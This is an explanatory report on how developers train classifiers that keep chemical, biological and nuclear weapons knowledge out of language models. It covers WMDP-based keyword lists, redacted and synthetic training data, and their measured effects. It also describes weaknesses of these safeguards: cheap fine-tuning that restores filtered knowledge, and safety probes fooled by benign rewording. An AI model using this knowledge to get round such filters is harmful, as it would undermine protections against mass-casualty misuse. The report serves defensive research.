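# Training hazard filters on benign and synthetic stand-in data

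## What hazard filters are and why they are trained on stand-in data

A hazard filter is a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. It flags technical text that would help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a pathogen more transmissible or producing a nerve agent. An AI developer can then remove this text from a language model's training data or block it when people use the model. Developers often group these subjects as CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

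People usually build a classifier by collecting a few thousand examples of what it should catch, which for a hazard filter would be real hazardous text. Many builders cannot get such text, and others would rather not keep it on their computers. They train the filter on stand-in data instead: published biology papers, documents with the dangerous parts removed, or examples that a language model wrote.

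### Where a filter works

Language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of their development. The developer gathers a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. A model can learn facts from its training text that are hard to remove later. Existing methods for removing knowledge from a finished model can leave some of it behind or damage other abilities, according to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which describes experiments at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

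A pretraining filter screens documents before the model learns from them. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, argues in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model ignorant of bomb-making is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a question. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can train away the refusals and run the model unmonitored. In the paper behind that post, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents with a keyword list and then a trained classifier, and pretrained models on what remained. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related papers. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool would undo part of the benefit.

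The other use of a filter is to screen conversations: the classifier scores the user's request, the model's reply or both, and the service blocks what scores too high. This works only where the developer controls the service. Anthropic lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections against biological and chemical misuse of Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026.

Mistakes in a conversation filter are easier to fix than mistakes in a pretraining filter. If a conversation filter keeps blocking harmless questions, biologists complain, and the developer can replace the filter without changing the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a repair in August 2026. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's written rules, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier to let more benign biology through. A pretraining filter's mistakes affect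 the finished model itself, and correcting them properly means pretraining again.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates training-data filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The obstacles it lists are the cost of scanning so much text, filtering errors, and damage to the dataset's quality.

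### How a classifier learns, and how its builders measure it

Suppose an archivist wants to find all the recipes in a newspaper archive. People label a few thousand articles "recipe" or "not a recipe". A training program then runs each article through a classifier, which produces a score between 0 and 1. The program compares the score with the label and adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the error. After many rounds, "simmer" and "tablespoon" raise the score and "parliament" lowers it, though nobody wrote these rules. The classifier comes to depend on whatever separates the two groups, including accidental differences. If all the labelled recipes came from a newspaper that printed its headlines in capitals, capitals would also raise the score.

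To turn scores into decisions, the archivist chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter flags an article. Say a test set of 1,000 fresh articles contains 50 recipes, and at a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags 60 articles, 40 of them recipes. Recall, the share of the recipes that the filter flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged articles that are recipes, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. If the archivist raises the threshold to 0.9 and the filter flags only 32 articles, 30 of them recipes, precision rises to 94% and recall falls to 60%.

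Researchers often report a single number, F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is 0.73 at both thresholds, although one misses twice as many recipes as the other. Someone who is mainly worried about missed recipes should look at recall and rely less on F1.

Precision also depends on how rare the target is. At the lower threshold, the filter wrongly flagged 20 of the 950 articles that weren't recipes, about 2%. If only 5 of the 1,000 articles had been recipes, the same error rates would give 4 correct flags and about 21 false ones, and precision would drop to 16%. Real hazardous documents are presumably very rare in web text, so precision on a test set that is half hazardous is a poor guide to how much good material a filter will remove.

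Then the archivist runs the filter on a box of nineteenth-century family letters. The cooks who wrote them gave no list of ingredients and measured butter by "the size of an egg". Recall might fall to 30%, and the newspaper test would not reveal it. The cause would be distribution shift, a difference between the data a filter was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. To detect the drop, the archivist would need labelled letters.

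### Why builders avoid the real text

Some hazardous text is illegal to possess. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Custodians such as nuclear security agencies and police units are allowed to hold such material but usually cannot give it to a company. They can help in other ways. For example, the US National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

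Much of the worrying biology falls under neither kind of law, and the concern there is that the collection could leak. Builders take on handling risk, the danger they create by collecting, reading, generating, storing or sharing material in order to build a filter. Leaking a training set is arguably worse than having the same documents scattered across the internet, because somebody has already found and checked them. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data may be the main bottleneck for someone who wants to retrain a filtered model on dangerous material, since anyone able to run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. Their yardstick is WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of multiple-choice questions with matching collections of papers, meant to stand in for weapons-relevant knowledge. WMDP is fairly harmless, yet it cost more than $200,000 to make. A labelled collection of truly dangerous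 material would spare an attacker that expense and the search for experts, though O'Brien and colleagues concede that nobody understands well how the effort behind such a dataset relates to the damage it could do.

Labels are scarce too. It takes a specialist to tell a routine laboratory protocol from one that removes a serious obstacle to a weapon. There are few such specialists, and every extra reader adds to the handling risk. Money does not entirely solve this. Even inside a leading AI company, Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they had a language model write some.

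Using the real text also prevents outsiders from checking the work. EleutherAI could be fairly open about its data and results because the knowledge it filtered was only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but still withheld the documents that their filters had removed.

### Three kinds of stand-in

Builders of hazard filters who can't use real hazardous documents can train a classifier on harmless text about related subjects, hazardous documents with the dangerous details removed, or synthetic imitations. For a filter meant to detect recipes, restaurant reviews would provide plenty of words about food, and recipes with the quantities and steps blanked out would show how a recipe is laid out. A machine could also write imitation recipes.

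Adjacent science is published, lawful research close in subject to a hazard, which builders use as the class to be flagged. The WMDP collection for biology holds 24,453 such papers. They have the vocabulary and untidiness of real scientific writing, but mostly lack practical instructions, troubleshooting and the assembling of many findings towards a harmful end. They also come from one genre, so a filter trained only on journal papers gets no examples of forum posts or laboratory notes. A filter that learns this class well will also flag lawful science, because that is what it was trained to flag.

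A redacted document is a text from which someone has cut, masked or replaced the dangerous details. It keeps the original's layout, tone and genre, including genres that journals don't publish. But the missing details may be the features that distinguish a dangerous document from a harmless one. Redaction can also leave a trace, such as a row of blanks or a stock phrase, and a classifier will learn to rely on it as readily as on the newspaper's capitals. A person or program must still process the original first, so redaction reduces handling risk but does not eliminate it.

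Generated near-hazard text is written by a language model to resemble hazardous content closely enough to train a filter. Ordinary models tend to refuse this task, so builders often use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They can request any amount of text and specify its topic, language or format. The text tends to be less varied than the work of many human authors, and its facts may be wrong, though errors may matter less for training a classifier than for someone using the text to do chemistry. If the imitation is accurate enough, the text is itself hazardous.

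### Training, testing and changing the subject

Researchers use the word "proxy" for three different practices, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

The classifier learns from stand-in data but then filters real documents, so its usefulness depends on transfer, meaning how well it performs on real hazardous text.

When builders test a filter on stand-in data, a high score shows only that it recognises stand-ins, whatever data it was trained on. Chen and colleagues built a test set using a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to WMDP questions as harmful documents and the ordinary model's answers to harmless science questions as the contrast. A classifier that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96, while a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. They then filtered real pretraining data and trained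 new models on it. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the new model's WMDP score, but adding the prompted classifier as a second step slightly raised it. They suggest that the cause was distribution shift between the model-written test documents and real ones. This explanation is a guess, but the reversal is good reason to distrust rankings based on synthetic tests. WMDP is also a stand-in, so even the second, more realistic test did not measure real hazardous knowledge.

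The remaining practice is to study a harmless topic in place of the dangerous one throughout an experiment. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model while keeping biology. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) targeted biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, and its comparison included a weak filter that dropped only biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge in models of up to about a billion parameters. These experiments are cheap, open and easy to repeat, and researchers can train and test on the topic itself because text about it is safe to collect. But because they train and test on the same topic, they cannot show whether a weapons filter built from stand-ins finds weapons text. *DETER* states that its results do not establish the same trends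 for hazardous capabilities.

The same filter can be classified differently depending on its purpose. O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove the knowledge that WMDP covers, and their filter was trained on the right material for that aim. If a developer used it to keep real weapons knowledge out of a model, it would count as a filter trained on stand-ins, and its published results would be much weaker evidence of how well it works.

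### What developers have disclosed

Most leading developers filter their pretraining data for safety in some form, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. How they train the filters is mostly unknown. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned removing harmful content before pretraining, but that none gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they filtered, or how they judged success. OpenAI's statements from that year are typical. In a document for its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company reported filtering out "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" by reusing existing CBRN filters. For GPT-5, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks, further filtering to reduce personal information, and safety classifiers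 to help keep out harmful content.

The 2026 documents add little. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its data cleaning and filtering as "including deduplication and classification". The experiments by Chen and colleagues give much more detail about methods, but they concern models trained for comparison and do not describe the filter used for any released Claude model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with a large open-weight model, reports filtering sexual content and personal data and leaves detectors for particular harms to future work.

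European law now requires a different kind of disclosure. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the aim is transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. On the official form, providers describe in general terms how they remove illegal content. OpenAI writes that its measures for GPT-6 Astra may include keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and model-based classifiers, but it does not say what data those classifiers were trained on. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists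 pornographic and violent content and child sexual abuse material as possible targets of its filtering and does not mention weapons. Summaries this thin are not unusual. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reviewed 80 summaries and found many vague or incomplete, and 46 models appeared to have none.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright claims. Neither reason has much to do with whether the filters work. Companies may have run good private tests, but outsiders have to judge hazard filters from fairly few published experiments, most of them on stand-ins. They need to learn from those experiments whether a filter trained on stand-ins also works on real hazardous text, and whether using stand-ins is still safer after accounting for the risks of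 producing and storing them.

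## Building the training set from benign science close to the hazard

The best-documented filter trained on adjacent science is the one that O'Brien and colleagues built in 2025, using examples from WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had designed that collection to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. It includes questions to check whether a model still has the knowledge, and texts that specify what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues used the texts to train a filter and the questions to test the resulting language models, so decisions made for unlearning also shaped the filter.

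### What WMDP covers

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. In biology, the lowest level is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do, and a model should keep it. The highest is something like a complete recipe for smallpox. The middle level is expert virology, and WMDP's biology questions come from it. They hypothesized that a model without the middle level would also lack much of what it needs for the highest.

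The question writers, who were academics and technical consultants, looked for precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. A precursor is an earlier step towards that knowledge. For example, research on making known pathogens spread more easily precedes the development of new ones. A neighbour belongs to the same topic as the sensitive material. Questions about chemical synthesis range from harmless to very sensitive, so the writers chose some near the boundary. A component is one part of something dangerous. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover one of these without the others.

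WMDP bases its 1,273 biology questions on a threat model, a description of the steps an attacker would have to take, from choosing an agent to building and testing it. The questions fall into six categories, including the history of bioweapons, viral vectors (viruses that researchers adapt to carry genes into cells) and developments that give more people access to pathogens. WMDP deliberately includes nothing about releasing pandemic pathogens beyond the historical questions, and it leaves out some areas of biology to avoid listing them in public. A filter trained on WMDP's papers will probably have similar gaps in the places where a developer would most want coverage.

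At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and outside lawyers helped to check the set against US export controls. Li and colleagues withheld 122 sensitive biology questions and used them as a private test. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions track more hazardous knowledge, although the same project wrote both sets. It is weaker evidence that a filter would generalise in the same way, because a model can lose two related kinds of knowledge together even when a classifier trained on documents of one kind misses documents of the other.

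The papers came from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The 24,453 flagged papers include the ones the questions came from. There are about 19 flagged papers per question, so it seems unlikely that an expert assessed each paper's hazard separately. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that Li and colleagues never published which questions came from which papers. The harmless collection contains 66,360 papers from across biology. Li and colleagues left out the flagged papers and used keywords to exclude others on the questions' topics.

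This keyword rule can let a classifier separate the flagged papers from the harmless ones by topic, without learning anything about danger. A paper on gene therapy might well match "viral vector" and drop out of the harmless collection, whether or not it contains anything hazardous. Viral vectors then appear often in the flagged papers and rarely in the harmless ones.

### Turning the papers into a keyword list

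O'Brien and colleagues had more than 400 million web documents to screen. Looking up words in a list is much cheaper than running a neural network, so they began with keywords:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the flagged papers and extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in general text.
2. The same model looked at each term by itself and judged whether it was relevant to biological risk.
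3. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology. Of the WMDP papers that contained a term, at least 40% had to be flagged papers. They settled on 40% after trying various values on held-out documents.

The final list has 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data. If it contains two or more, the pipeline either removes it or passes it to a classifier, depending on how strict the builder wants to be. About 8.4% of the web documents contained two or more.

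A published random sample of 100 terms from the list includes the names of viruses, but also "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), "Taq DNA polymerase" (an enzyme for routine copying of DNA), "Dulbecco's modified Eagle medium" (a standard broth for growing cells) and a commercial kit for extracting DNA. A paper on breeding tomatoes could easily contain two terms like these.

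Llama evidently counted a wide range of material as relevant to biological risk. The 40% rule is also looser than it sounds. Flagged papers make up 27% of the two collections, so a term with no connection to the hazard would score about 27%. To reach 40%, a term needs to be only about 1.8 times as common in flagged papers as in general ones, and plenty of ordinary laboratory terms meet that threshold.

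### Training the classifier on more than papers

For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model used to classify text. It can read 8,192 tokens at once. They split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored too high. Two older models, BERT and SciBERT, did worse, probably because they can read less text at once.

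The WMDP collections consist almost entirely of scientific papers, and the researchers worried that a classifier trained on them would miss the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. They tried to reduce this risk in three ways.

In one approach, Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, rewrote each flagged paper as a lecture, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers. For the lectures, the researchers instructed it to keep the technical terms and numbers and to add rhetorical questions and cues for slides. They kept all versions of a paper in the same split of the data so that the classifier could not train on a paper and then be tested on its lecture version, which would have inflated the results.

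The training set also included examples from economics, physics, chemistry, law and offensive cybersecurity, all labeled harmless. Even hacking guides got this label because the filter targeted only one hazard. A developer who wants to catch several hazards would need a separate classifier for each, or different labels.

Finally, Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had picked out. The researchers had first tuned its instructions on held-out data. With these additions, the training set came to 198,184 documents:

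| Source of training documents | Flagged | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP's own collections | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten as lectures, exams and articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The web documents are probably the most useful addition. They are the kind of text the filter will screen, and many of them use suspicious vocabulary but have harmless content. The keyword rule had kept such text out of WMDP's general biology papers. Llama labeled only about 11% of the web documents as containing the targeted knowledge. However, the classifier learns Llama's mistakes along with its correct labels. And because all the web documents matched the keyword list, they cannot help with hazardous pages that avoid the listed terms.

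Rewriting helps less than one might expect from the number of documents. It changes a paper's form but not its subject matter, and a lecture written by a small model is presumably tidier than a transcript of someone talking. Rewrites also make up 68% of the flagged examples but only 14% of the harmless ones, so a classifier could use Llama's writing style as a clue that a document belongs to the flagged class. Such a classifier would do well on a test set containing the same kind of rewrites and worse on real lectures. A builder who copies the method should make rewrites an equal share of both classes.

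The version of filtering that used the most computation added only 0.83% to the total for training the language model. Generating synthetic data took about half of that addition, and training the classifier took about 2% of it.

### How the filtered models performed

O'Brien and colleagues trained a baseline model on unfiltered data and other models on filtered data, all with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model first on 500 billion tokens of web text. In the second phase, called annealing, they used 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and more worked instructions. In either phase, they could filter with the keyword list alone or add the classifier. Using the list alone is stricter, because the classifier can only restore documents that the list flagged.

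The original WMDP questions are easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore used two altered versions. For the "robust" version, they discarded every question that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. For the "cloze" version, which has 1,076 questions, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer. They measured general ability as the average score on four common benchmarks, including MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects.

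| Filter in first phase | Filter in annealing | WMDP robust | WMDP cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

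Filtering lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing, but the filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above guessing on the robust version. General ability hardly changed. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the apparent improvement in some averages comes largely from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

Lack of knowledge about the subject explains the filtered models' low WMDP scores better than unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions, which the filter may have removed from their training data. To test whether the format mattered, O'Brien and colleagues gave the baseline and one filtered model extra training on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained.

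The keyword list seems to account for most of the filtering's effect. Averaged over the two WMDP versions, the four filtered models score within about a point of each other, and on tests of this size chance alone can shift a score by a point or two. The classifier helped by reducing the amount of data removed. The list alone removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in annealing, and adding the classifier cut the annealing figure to 4.96%. These results support the claim that a model learns little of what WMDP tests if its developer removes roughly a twelfth of the documents, chosen for their biological jargon. They are much weaker evidence that rewriting papers and labelling web pages solved the problem of other genres. The test questions and the papers used to train the filter also both came from WMDP, which favours the filter.

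In a post from autumn 2026, lead author Kyle O'Brien (2026) worried that the paper had been too optimistic and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. The paper had reported that attackers can still fine-tune on the missing material or put it in the prompt, but O'Brien now thinks it should have stressed this more. In 2025, a model's ability to use dangerous documents from a search seemed to matter little, since a person with the search tool could read them unaided. O'Brien no longer finds this reassuring, because agents now give a great deal of help even to people who know a subject well.

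### How close to the hazard to draw the class

A narrow class removes less lawful science, but only specialists can label it. It also leaves more of the precursors in the training data, and a capable model might work out the rest from those. A broad class such as "virology" is easy to label but removes a lot of useful knowledge.

WMDP uses both approaches. Li and colleagues flagged biology papers by topic. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for relevant terms, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical offensive detail, and flagged those that scored 9 or more. That rule does not flag a textbook chapter about hacking that gives no usable instructions. A biology filter built this way would let many more papers through, but someone would have to decide which laboratory details matter to an attacker, and builders turn to adjacent science partly because they lack people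 who can do that.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) directly compares classes of different widths, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Databases record which organism each protein comes from, so the researchers could remove exactly the class they had chosen, without classifier errors affecting the comparison. The widest class contained all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms. The next contained only the viral proteins, the third only proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and the narrowest only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

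Removing wide classes of proteins from the training data barely affected predictions for other proteins. Prediction error on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 nats, the usual unit for such errors, while Maiwald and colleagues measured increases of around 0.4 on viral proteins in their second-largest model. The benefit varied greatly between viral families, though. When they removed all viral proteins from the training data of their largest model, about three quarters of the loss in predicting viral sequences came from a single family, the retroviruses. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, results for the influenza family barely changed. Removing a class that contains the hazard can therefore do little about the part that worries people most. Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

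Filtering text may damage other knowledge more than filtering proteins does, because a single article can mix vaccine research, basic cell biology and hazardous methods, whereas a protein either comes from a virus or doesn't. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* offers a closer comparison, since its experiments removed medicine and tried to keep biology. It compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, and used biology preprints to measure the damage to biology, the field closest to medicine. The experiments used models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of the text. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology, because the model could still learn from the rest of an article that had one medical paragraph.

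Token filtering also reduced the ability to predict medical text more than document filtering did. After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

Some evidence suggests that this treatment would suit WMDP's papers too. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, includes an experiment on a model whose training data O'Brien and colleagues had filtered with the keyword list alone. The researchers trained the model further on a mixture that was 85% flagged WMDP papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its score on the biology questions. Filtering out tokens based on these estimates raised the model's error on the questions by 0.062,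 compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random. So the knowledge that WMDP tests is concentrated in some parts of the papers, and a label on the whole paper shows only roughly where it is. Labeling individual words, however, takes more complex methods than labeling whole papers.

### Choosing the harmless examples

The harmless examples help set the classifier's boundary by showing it what to let through. In WMDP's unlearning experiments, Li and colleagues had collected the 66,360 general biology papers as examples of what a model should keep, but they used Wikipedia text instead because their method worked better when the text to keep was very different from the text to forget. One model's score in college biology then fell from 68% to 63%, and its score in introductory virology fell from 52% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. Li and colleagues attributed the losses to the Wikipedia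 text, which could not show the method exactly which knowledge to keep. Unlearning and classification are different procedures, but a classifier trained without harmless virology also lacks examples of virology it should let through.

Papers from the closest benign fields, such as vaccine trials, hospital infection control and veterinary virology, seem to be the best ones to train on, but some may contain details that the filter should catch. If the builder labels those papers harmless, the classifier learns to let the details through. Excluding papers by keyword is an easy way to avoid that mistake, but it produces a filter that flags the whole topic. The builder can instead have an expert read the close papers before using them. If the budget for experts is limited, these borderline papers are probably the best use of it, since a non-expert can confirm that a paper on soil chemistry is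 harmless.

A small number of examples from distant fields is still useful. Without physics, law or computing in the training set, a classifier trained on biology might respond unpredictably to any dense technical writing. But distant examples are easy to classify, so adding thousands more raises measured accuracy without improving the filter's decisions on text close to the hazard. The web documents that matched the keyword list are harder to classify, and a builder can use as many as they are able to label. These documents made up 41% of the harmless examples in the training set that O'Brien and colleagues used.

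### What the filter removes by mistake

The researchers published some randomly chosen documents that both the keyword list and the classifier had flagged. One is a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19. Another is the Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. Others include a set of French translations with a sentence about drought monitoring, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering, which was flagged for no obvious reason.

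The pandemic stories are to be expected, because the term list was drawn from papers. "Coronaviruses" is among the sampled terms. In a collection of biology papers it is a reasonable sign of virology, but on the web after 2020 it also appears in articles about schools, sport and share prices. O'Brien and colleagues applied the 40% rule to collections that contained no such articles, so the rule could not remove the term. They suspect that the translations failed because the classifier had trained only on English. A builder could fix some of these errors by also applying the 40% rule to the labelled web documents and dropping terms that mostly bring in harmless pages.

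Most of what the filter removed from the annealing data was scientific literature. The printed samples, a review of Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, have no apparent connection to weapons. Whether removing them was a mistake depends on what the filter is meant to catch, because the papers are close to WMDP's subjects but would help almost no one planning an attack.

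O'Brien and colleagues write in their blog post that the small effect on benchmarks made them think underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering, and that better filters should remove far less. The benchmarks support this for general knowledge. They are less informative about the knowledge closest to the target, because the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of the separate biology score on the grounds that both overlap with WMDP. They also did not measure the filter's error rate on the real training data, since labelling enough of it would have been too much work. A developer whose customers include hospitals or vaccine companies would want to know that error rate, and the effect on virology and medical genomics, before removing 8% of the corpus.

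Wrongly flagged documents could matter more if developers go beyond filtering. *DETER*, which used medicine as a harmless target, filtered the corpus and also trained the model during pretraining to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. A billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much further training text to regain the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model as it needed after filtering alone. An ordinary filter that wrongly flags an article on hepatitis only removes it from the training data, and the model may learn the same facts elsewhere. If the developer also used flagged documents for this kind of suppression, the article would push the model away from those facts.

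## Building the training set from redacted or altered documents

Texts from adjacent science don't include laboratory notes, forum posts or step-by-step protocols. A builder who wants a filter to recognise these formats could start with hazardous examples and remove whatever makes them dangerous. How much the classifier can learn from the altered documents depends on what remains in them.

The most detailed public accounts of building a hazard filter come from O'Brien et al. and Chen et al., but neither team trained a filter on redacted weapons text. The closest evidence comes from work on harmful chatbot requests, hospital records and diplomatic cables.

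### Four ways to disarm a document

Suppose someone is building a filter for a children's cookery website to catch recipes that involve boiling sugar, which can cause severe burns. They have some toffee recipes but would rather not keep usable copies. One recipe contains the line "Boil 400 g of sugar with 120 ml of water to 150 °C, then pour onto an oiled tray."

| Alteration | What the line becomes | What a classifier can still use |
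|---|---|---|
| Cut the passage | "Then pour onto an oiled tray." | The surrounding text, the layout and any visible gap |
| Mask names and quantities | "Boil XXX of XXX with XXX of XXX to XXX, then pour onto an oiled tray." | The verbs, the order of steps and the marks |
| Invent replacements | "Boil 300 g of honey with 200 ml of milk to 90 °C, then pour onto an oiled tray." | The verbs and order of steps, plus realistic names and quantities |
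| Rewrite it so that it is wrong | "Stir the sugar into cold water and leave it on an oiled tray to set overnight." | The subject and vocabulary, with false claims about how they fit together |

Cutting out the dangerous passages is the easiest method to check, because a reviewer can see that they are gone, but it creates a labelling problem. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), which covers finding exempt material in government files, assesses each paragraph separately because sensitive documents also contain paragraphs that officials could release. If a builder cuts the sensitive paragraphs and labels the rest "hazardous", the classifier trains on harmless paragraphs with the wrong label. It may learn to detect text that tends to surround dangerous passages, such as equipment lists and safety warnings. Real hazardous documents also contain such text, so the filter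 might flag some of them, but also many ordinary laboratory manuals.

Masking details in a document keeps the sequence of steps. A placeholder that names the type of detail, such as "TEMPERATURE", preserves more than a row of Xs because the classifier can learn that a temperature belongs there.

Invented values leave no redaction marks and keep the text fluent, but they have to be consistent with one another. A drink of honey and milk at 90 °C is plausible, but a program that chose each value separately might write an instruction to boil flour at 12 °C. A classifier could learn to recognise such inconsistencies.

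Rewriting gives the builder the most freedom but needs the most expert checking, because someone has to confirm that the errors fall in the steps that matter. The risk of handling any of these versions depends on what a reader could still work out from it.

### How a filter learns the redaction marks

Suppose the builder trains the filter on 500 masked toffee recipes, labelled "flag", and 500 ordinary soup recipes, labelled "harmless". Every toffee recipe contains "XXX", and no soup recipe does. The classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by looking for "XXX", and it will also get a perfect score on a test set of masked toffee recipes and ordinary soup recipes.

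Then someone submits a real toffee recipe. It has no redaction marks, and it contains "400 g" and "150 °C". Only the harmless recipes in the training set had numbers, so these numbers may lower its score. The filter has learned that complete recipes are safe, which is nearly the opposite of what the builder wanted.

Masking the soup recipes in the same way fixes this, because the classifier then has to use what remains, such as "oiled tray" or advice on wrapping sweets in paper, which are reasonable clues. Deleting the Xs doesn't fix it, because numbers would still be missing only from the toffee recipes. The choice of harmless examples also matters. If the builder had used news reports instead of soups, the classifier could have separated the groups by the general pattern of a recipe, and the filter would flag soup recipes.

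Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, measured how much such marks can inflate a score. They used leaked US diplomatic cables that officials had labelled as classified or unclassified. The text also contained signs of these labels, such as "(S)" for secret at the start of a paragraph or a notice forbidding distribution on the internet. A simple classifier based on word counts was 99.0% accurate on the raw cables. The same method was 86.26% accurate on 16,000 cables from which the researchers had removed the marks. The researchers may also have sampled the two sets differently, so the marks may not account for the whole gap.

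Language models also learn to reproduce redaction marks. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, trained models on hospital notes in which bracketed labels had replaced names, dates and other identifiers, about 6% of the text. Given a blank after "Dr.", one of these models filled in an asterisk, while a model trained on the same notes with invented names filled in "Jones". They then trained both kinds of model further to find identifiers in unmarked notes, and neither was consistently better. So a final round of training on unmarked text may undo much of the damage. But the identifiers in those notes were also invented, so the experiment didn't test the models on real ones.

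A detector that has never learned the redaction marks can fail in the opposite way, by missing the masked items. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced identifiers with asterisks and ran existing detectors over the text. Two conventional detectors found between 0% and 5% of the masked items. A small language model found 6% to 58%, depending on the test set, and 55% to 77% once its instructions included a sentence explaining the asterisks. With that explanation, the model was only looking for asterisks, which a one-line search could find almost perfectly.

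### Detectors that follow the form of a request

Removing the marks still leaves the form of the document, and a classifier can depend on form even when the harmful words are present. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Probes are simple classifiers trained on the signals inside a language model as it processes a text. They were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the same collections.

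The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content in each request with something benign while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Every altered request was harmless, so a probe that detected actual harm should have flagged none of them. Instead, accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, to between 8% and 37%.

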